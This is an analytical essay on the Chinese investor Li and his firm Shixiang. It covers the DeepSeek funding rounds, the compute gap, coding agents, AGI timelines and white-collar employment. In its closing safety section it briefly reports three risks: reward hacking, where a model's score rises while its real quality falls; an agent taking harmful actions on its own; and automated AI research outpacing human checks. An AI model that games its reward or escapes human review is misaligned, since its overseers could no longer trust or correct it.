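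Lin based the lower figure mainly on compute, estimating that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much as China. Lin said American labs used much of theirs for next-generation research, whereas serving customers used up most of what Chinese labs had. If a follower needs a tenth of the pioneer's compute, as the participants of January 2025 had thought, a lab with a tenth can barely keep up, with nothing left for exploring, and a lab with a hundredth falls behind. Both compute estimates are rough, and Lin's compares countries, not single labs, but together they suggest that a follower would find it very hard to become the leader without more chips. Yao accordingly named lithography (printing circuits onto silicon) as the main obstacle, along with chip software, but thought China already had the advantage in electricity and construction.

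Li pressed Lin on whether the widening gap was frightening. Lin replied that nobody in the field could let themselves be afraid, and that being useful mattered more than being first. Lin also saw some benefit in having few chips, because it forces a lab to design its algorithms and computing systems to fit each other, which labs with plenty of chips have little reason to do.

Tang was blunter in a talk that day, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Tang said that people who thought China's open models had overtaken America's were fooling themselves, and that the gap "might still be widening" because American labs keep most of their models closed. That secrecy makes the gap hard to measure, but doesn't show that it is growing. Still, Tang ran a company that had just gone public and had every reason to say the gap was closing.

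The speakers agreed more about customers. Yao said American businesses were more willing to pay for software, so many Chinese teams sold abroad. Lin had heard from American companies about AI being used for coding on a scale that did not yet exist in China. Yang expected China to do best in consumer products, as it had with WeChat, and thought Chinese companies could learn from Palantir, an American firm that sends its engineers to work inside customers' organizations. Tang said that after DeepSeek's rise, Zhipu had concluded that the chatbot contest was over and had bet on coding.

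They also agreed that Chinese labs avoided risk. Yao said that Chinese teams master a method within months once someone has proved it works, but few will work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether they can succeed. Yao also complained that Chinese labs, except DeepSeek, were obsessed with benchmark scores. Lin recalled that rich Americans had invested in electric cars even though early models leaked and some people died in accidents, and doubted that rich Chinese people would have done the same. Both Lin and Tang found researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s bolder than older ones.

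Li mostly asked questions, though the phrase "from follower to leader" implied that China was behind. At the end, Li called for giving young researchers more compute and three to five years of patience, so that China might one day have its own Ilya Sutskever.

### Shixiang's stake in DeepSeek

Five months later Li's firm, Shixiang, bought into DeepSeek. The lab closed its first outside funding round on 16 June 2026, raising about 51 billion yuan. Liang personally contributed 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported that a stock-exchange filing by a luggage manufacturer with an indirect stake confirmed the size of the round. The only figure for Shixiang's investment is a press report in Huxiu, which puts it at about 1.5 billion yuan, or some $220 million.

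Shixiang's investment amounts to less than half a percent of DeepSeek but about a seventh of the assets that F4 Fund credits to Shixiang, although some of the money may have come from clients who joined for this deal. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and cannot sell for five years. Only a state AI fund got a vote. The five-year term is at the upper end of the three to five years of patience that Li had asked for in January.

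Shixiang also joined the second round, which closed on 22 October. The round raised about 100 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at 500 billion yuan before the new money. On paper, Shixiang's June stake had gained roughly a fifth to a quarter in value in four months. Between the two rounds, Shixiang had been raising a new fund, which reached 3.65 billion yuan.

Anything Li has said about DeepSeek since June 2026 therefore comes from a part-owner. The lock-up removes the incentive to talk up the price for a quick sale, but a firm that is raising money on the strength of a holding benefits when others admire that holding, and DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares. Investors also have reason to say little. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts that minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked in late July. Liang suspended talks on the second round, reportedly because the first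 had attracted too much noise. An investor hoping to join the next round will be careful about criticizing the company in public, or discussing it at all.

Li's earlier material is less affected by a conflict of interest, though not entirely free of one. DeepSeek was not open to outside investors in January 2025. But when it later raised money, Liang chose most of the investors personally, and funds that Liang did not know and that lacked a public name did not get in. Li's well-known research channel was therefore an asset in competing to invest, whether or not Li planned it that way.

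### Models and chips in late 2026

On 17 October DeepSeek updated its V4.1 Flash model. It scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, ahead of Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic had released ten days earlier. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line, so the result shows Chinese strength in cheap models, which Shixiang's staff expected to supply most of the tokens. American labs still have the strongest models and lead by months. Tang's warning applies to any more exact figure, because outsiders cannot test the labs' unreleased models.

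The gap in hardware is greater. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia that would draw a gigawatt of power and hold at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. In the January 2025 discussion, someone wondered what the team might do with 100,000 or 200,000 chips. At the September price of about 250,000 yuan each, the planned chips would cost 40 billion yuan, which DeepSeek can now afford, but Huawei could promise it only about 16,000. Huxiu cites Liang's estimate that four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip and are two years behind in design. By that estimate, the first delivery would equal about 4,000 Nvidia chips and the finished site about 40,000, less than half of what xAI was installing in Memphis in 2024.

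Huawei engineers now work permanently in DeepSeek's offices and feed the lab's requirements into the design of the next chip. Lin had told the AGI-Next audience about missing such a chance in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers asked what models would look like in three years and Lin did not dare to answer. Until September, the market expected DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips only to run finished models. By October, DeepSeek reportedly might begin pretraining on them at the end of the year, while still looking for more chips from Nvidia.

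## Coding, agents and the approach to AGI, late 2024 to 2026

After OpenAI's o1 came out, Li and Zhang talked less about how labs train models and more about what customers would pay to have models do. In their fifth quarterly report, a New Year conversation for 2025, they argued that AI products were converging on the goal of becoming "the next Google". In the sixth, from the first half of 2025, they identified coding and agents as the main line of progress towards AGI. The seventh followed later that year, the eighth on 24 December 2025 and the ninth in April 2026. By then they were calling coding AGI's "second act" and comparing models to a new operating system.

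### From search to code

Google was the obvious target because people use its search engine to find information and advertisers use it to reach them. A chatbot that answers questions directly could take over both roles. In the eighth report, Li put the split between Google Search and ChatGPT at 85 to 15, compared with 95 to 5 earlier. These figures are approximate because they come from a software-generated transcript of 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录's *127. 大模型季报跨年对谈* (2025), which has no speaker labels and many garbled numbers. Tang Jie recalled at AGI-Next that Zhipu had once expected chat to replace search, but Google had reinvented its own product instead.

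Li and Zhang suggested in April 2024 that the age of AGI might not need a killer app, only an agent that was available everywhere. Programming was the first field in which such agents became clearly useful. It also suits the RL that labs now use to train models, because a computer can run a program and reward the model if the tests pass, without a human judge, while most office work has no comparable test.

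In December 2025 Li gave a more commercial explanation, comparing coding and ChatGPT to the books Amazon sold in its early years. Selling books gave Amazon warehouses, deliveries and customers, so it could then add other goods. Likewise, a lab that has learned to collect data and train a model for coding can go on to spreadsheets, presentations and finance. The comparison depends on Li's view that models do well mainly on the kinds of task in their training data. It is imperfect because Amazon could store other goods in the same warehouses, while a lab entering law has to find new experts and new ways to check the answers.

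Li's choice of coding was not unusual by then. His firm had noticed Anthropic's focus on it in 2024, and Zhipu also chose to focus on coding early in 2025. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison dated the turning point to November 2025, when, by his account, the lead for best model changed five times between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Better coding models also speed up the labs' own work, because researchers write programs to train new models and run experiments. In April 2026, four of Li's colleagues said that the share of code written by people had fallen from 70 or 80 percent to below 5 percent, according to their show notes on Pod Engine. It is unclear from the notes whose code they meant. In *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Infobae (2026) cites a securities filing for Anthropic's own figure, which is slightly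 less extreme. People there still wrote up to a tenth of the code, even though Anthropic is probably ahead of most other companies.

Writing the code is only part of research. Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method. The better model achieved 15 percent of the gain from a recent human-designed method it had not seen.

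### How errors add up

Agents do long tasks, and a small error rate matters more as the task gets longer. Li's colleagues discussed how to stop several agents working together from multiplying a 95 percent success rate into a disaster. If a task has twenty steps and every one must succeed, the chance of finishing it is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that gets 95 percent of steps right therefore fails at almost two in three of these tasks. To finish 95 percent of them, it would need to get about 99.7 percent of steps right.

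The calculation assumes that a failure at one step doesn't affect the chance of failure at the next. Real failures tend to cluster. Suppose half the tasks are easy and every step succeeds, while in the other half each step succeeds 90 percent of the time. The average success rate per step is still 95 percent, but the agent now finishes about 56 percent of the tasks. The agent can also finish fewer tasks than calculated, because an early misunderstanding may spoil everything that follows.

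The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. If a test catches four-fifths of the errors, and the agent then gets one more attempt with the usual 95 percent chance of success, each step succeeds about 98.8 percent of the time and the whole task about 79 percent. This is another advantage of coding, where tests are easy to run and an agent can undo a bad change. Yang Qiang also warned at AGI-Next that errors compound exponentially when agents work in a chain. That is true of a chain without checks, and much of the engineering around agents consists of adding checks.

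### ChatGPT, Anthropic and the "AI war"

Zhang introduced the December 2025 episode by saying that realism had returned to discussions of AGI. Li rejected the idea of an AI bubble and described an "AI war" in which two alliances were forming, one around OpenAI and the other around Google. He expected that if either company grew too strong, others would unite against it.

The comparison with war explains why companies keep spending when the returns are uncertain, but it gives investors no reason to expect a profit. Li said that the losers would lose their capital. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A fall of that size shows that investors had good reason to ask about a bubble, though it doesn't prove there was one.

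Li had a rough calculation for how OpenAI might earn its money. He imagined four billion monthly users in 2030, with a tenth of them paying $200 a year:

4 billion × 10% × $200 = $80 billion a year

Li thought 400 million subscribers reasonable because Microsoft Office has about as many. But, as he noted, employers pay for many Office subscriptions, and four billion users would be roughly half of humanity. By Li's account, OpenAI forecast more than $200 billion in revenue for 2030, so subscriptions would supply at most two-fifths. Much of the rest would have to come from work that companies now pay people to do.

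ChatGPT had the most monthly users of any AI app in October 2025, and Google's Gemini came fifth, behind three Chinese apps, according to Wrede (2025), in *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top*. By Li's figures, Gemini had 20 to 25 percent as many monthly users as ChatGPT, but only about 10 percent of them used it on a given day, compared with 25 percent for ChatGPT, so Gemini had about a tenth as many daily users. Li considered such numbers more important than benchmark scores. He said Meta would need a hit on ChatGPT's scale to justify the $120 billion he expected it to invest in 2026, and that another leading model would be mere homework. CNA reported that Meta's agent Muse had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October 2026, a good start but still far from ChatGPT's scale.

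Four months later, his colleagues described value differently. They said internet companies had calculated it by multiplying daily users by the advertising income from each. They now expected companies to multiply the tokens their models use by the price of a task, so a large audience was no longer enough and the most demanding 1 percent of users were worth competing for. Yao Shunyu had made a similar point at AGI-Next when he said that most chatbot users don't need a model that can reason about advanced algebra, and that daily use often has nothing to do with a model's intelligence.

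This favours Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses. Lin Junyang admired how closely the company worked with its customers and said its move into finance had come from conversations with them. Li's colleagues named law and health as further fields and put the white-collar wages this strategy targets at $40 trillion a year. The labs' income would likely be much smaller. If AI took over a tenth of that work at a tenth of the wage, they would collect $400 billion a year.

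Li recommended owning several of the leading companies because the lead could change five times in a month, and he cut OpenAI's weight in his ideal AGI portfolio from about 40 percent to about 25 percent. This advice is sensible, and it also suits his firm, which launched an index of AI companies.

### Models as an operating system

An operating system runs other companies' programs, and its owner can absorb the best of them. If models play the same role, a software company has to offer something the model's owner can't easily add. Li advised founders to collect data that nobody else has. He also talked about an "agentic web", where agents would visit sites and use services on people's behalf. A company whose product is mostly screens for people to click would then have less to sell.

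His colleagues went further, arguing that only model companies could build a production-grade harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and checks. Their example was OpenClaw, an agent that many people in China had rushed to install and then uninstall. They still thought its design was instructive because users reached it through a messaging app and scheduled jobs let it act without a prompt.

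Yao partly disagreed. For business customers, Yao expected the model and the application to separate, since few product teams can train a first-rate model and an agent also depends on the tools and information around it. Li's colleagues may be right about the hardest work, where the lab can train the model and the harness together, but the code editor Cursor succeeded as an independent company without starting as a lab.

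Zhang's programme has also carried a more radical objection. On 3 September 2026 she released a conversation about the history of industries with Zeng Ming, formerly Alibaba's chief strategy officer. Its title, as listed on Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, includes the prediction that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably not be the big winners of the AI-native era. The early web offers precedents for this view in Netscape and Yahoo, which led at first but lost to companies that started later. But Amazon, Li's own comparison, began in the same years and survived. If Zeng is right, an investor who owned all of today's leading labs could still miss the eventual winner.

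### Online learning

Li described the next paradigm as online learning, or continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its users after release. Answering millions of questions does not improve the model underlying today's ChatGPT. Li roughly estimated that pretraining was 70 to 80 percent of the way through its development and RL 30 to 50 percent, while online learning was only starting. He compared online learning to nuclear fusion, which would change everything if it worked. He hoped to see the first signs in 2026. But he said online learning might need longer context, so that a model can take in more at once, and techniques such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged.

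When Li asked the AGI-Next panel about self-learning, Yao replied that it was already happening gradually. Cursor was training on live user data every few hours, according to the transcript on Geopolitechs. Yao thought the main obstacle was that nobody had defined what success would look like. Lin agreed that self-learning would be central but doubted that ordinary conversations make models smarter, and said that longer context often makes them worse. Whether Li's forecast has come true depends on how online learning is defined. Retraining every few hours is one kind, but Li meant a model that learns quickly from much less data, and Cursor's method is not evidence of that.

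### What counts as AGI, and when

Li has talked about the route to AGI more than the date of arrival.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Li and Zhang | AGI is a marathon and a great construction project |
| September 2024 | Li and his firm | Self-play RL opens the "second half" of AGI |
| First half of 2025 | Li and Zhang | Coding and agents are the main line |
| December 2025 | Li | Existing methods can very probably make models smarter than most white-collar workers |
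| April 2026 | Li and Zhang | Coding is AGI's "second act" |
| April 2026 | Four colleagues | Coding reaches AGI before other fields |

None of these statements includes a year. The December 2025 statement is the easiest to test, but being "smarter" is a weaker standard than being able to do the job. Li added that replacement would depend on whether AI or a person was cheaper, with electricity essentially AI's only cost.

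The statement also leaves out physical work, where Li expected much slower progress. In December 2025, he placed robotics somewhere between "GPT-0.5" and GPT-1, and thought it might take about three years to reach the equivalent of GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote fluent but unreliable text. He was encouraged that Generalist, a robotics startup, had reported a scaling law for robots. On this timetable, an AGI that could also do manual work would not arrive before the 2030s.

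At AGI-Next, Li asked Yao whether a more precise forecast, which he attributed to "some" people, was realistic: that agents might handle one to two weeks of human work by 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the evaluation group METR (2026), provides a way to check. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models reached 27 hours, a little over three working days, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, models will reach a 40-hour week in late January 2027 and two weeks around mid-May.

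If a 50 percent success rate is good enough, the forecast was too optimistic by only a matter of months. METR's tasks are also mostly software with checkable answers, the area where Li expected progress first. The earlier arithmetic helps explain the speed. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success at each step has an even chance of finishing a task of thirteen or fourteen steps, and raising that rate to 97.5 percent extends the task to about twenty-seven steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage, so small, steady improvements in reliability look like very rapid progress in METR's measure.

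### The last generation of white-collar workers?

At the end of 2025, Shixiang's staff predicted that "we may be the last generation of white-collar workers", and by April 2026 they were saying that this looked more and more like a fact. Hiring of young people is a better test of the prediction than layoffs, because a generation is the last only if nobody follows it into white-collar work.

Some American evidence is consistent with the firm's view. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to hires that companies never made and named AI as a possible cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*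 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

The decline Burning Glass measured began in the spring of 2023, when no model could do a day's office work alone, so AI can hardly explain all of it. Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

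The firm's prediction focused on the right group, since the clearest effects are among people starting work. But intake has shrunk and is still far from zero. Yao said in January that one reason for the delay was that companies had barely learned to use the models they already had. Yao estimated that better deployment alone could increase the returns ten or a hundred times.

### Safety

Safety was a visible part of the firm's early work. In March 2023 its podcast was called *Alignment*, the field's word for making an AI system do what people intend. It still had that name in January 2024, but the name was gone from the show notes by April. Participants in the first episode spent about six minutes discussing why it matters to be able to interpret large models. The reading list included an OpenAI study showing that when a model trains too hard against an imperfect reward, its score keeps rising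 while the real quality of its answers falls. That problem became more important once labs moved to RL.

Misalignment and regulation are harder to find in Li's later conversations. The published outlines of his January, April and June 2024 episodes with Zhang contain thirty-one segment titles, and none concerns either topic. The outlines cover business models, chips and the competition between labs at length. They may omit passing remarks, so they are evidence of Li's priorities but not of his beliefs.

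At AGI-Next, Lin said that an agent that acts on its own can do the wrong thing as well as say it, and gave the example of throwing a bomb into a conference hall. Li's next question was whether self-improvement or automated AI researchers would produce the first breakthrough in self-learning. Li was moderating and may have changed the subject only to keep to the programme.

Li's colleagues were more openly worried in April 2026, when they called the loop created by half-automated AI research the most frightening part of the progress in coding. The fear is reasonable, because a lab that uses models to build better models may improve them faster than people can check them. According to the published outline, they spent less than four minutes on coding and this loop together before moving on to the harness.
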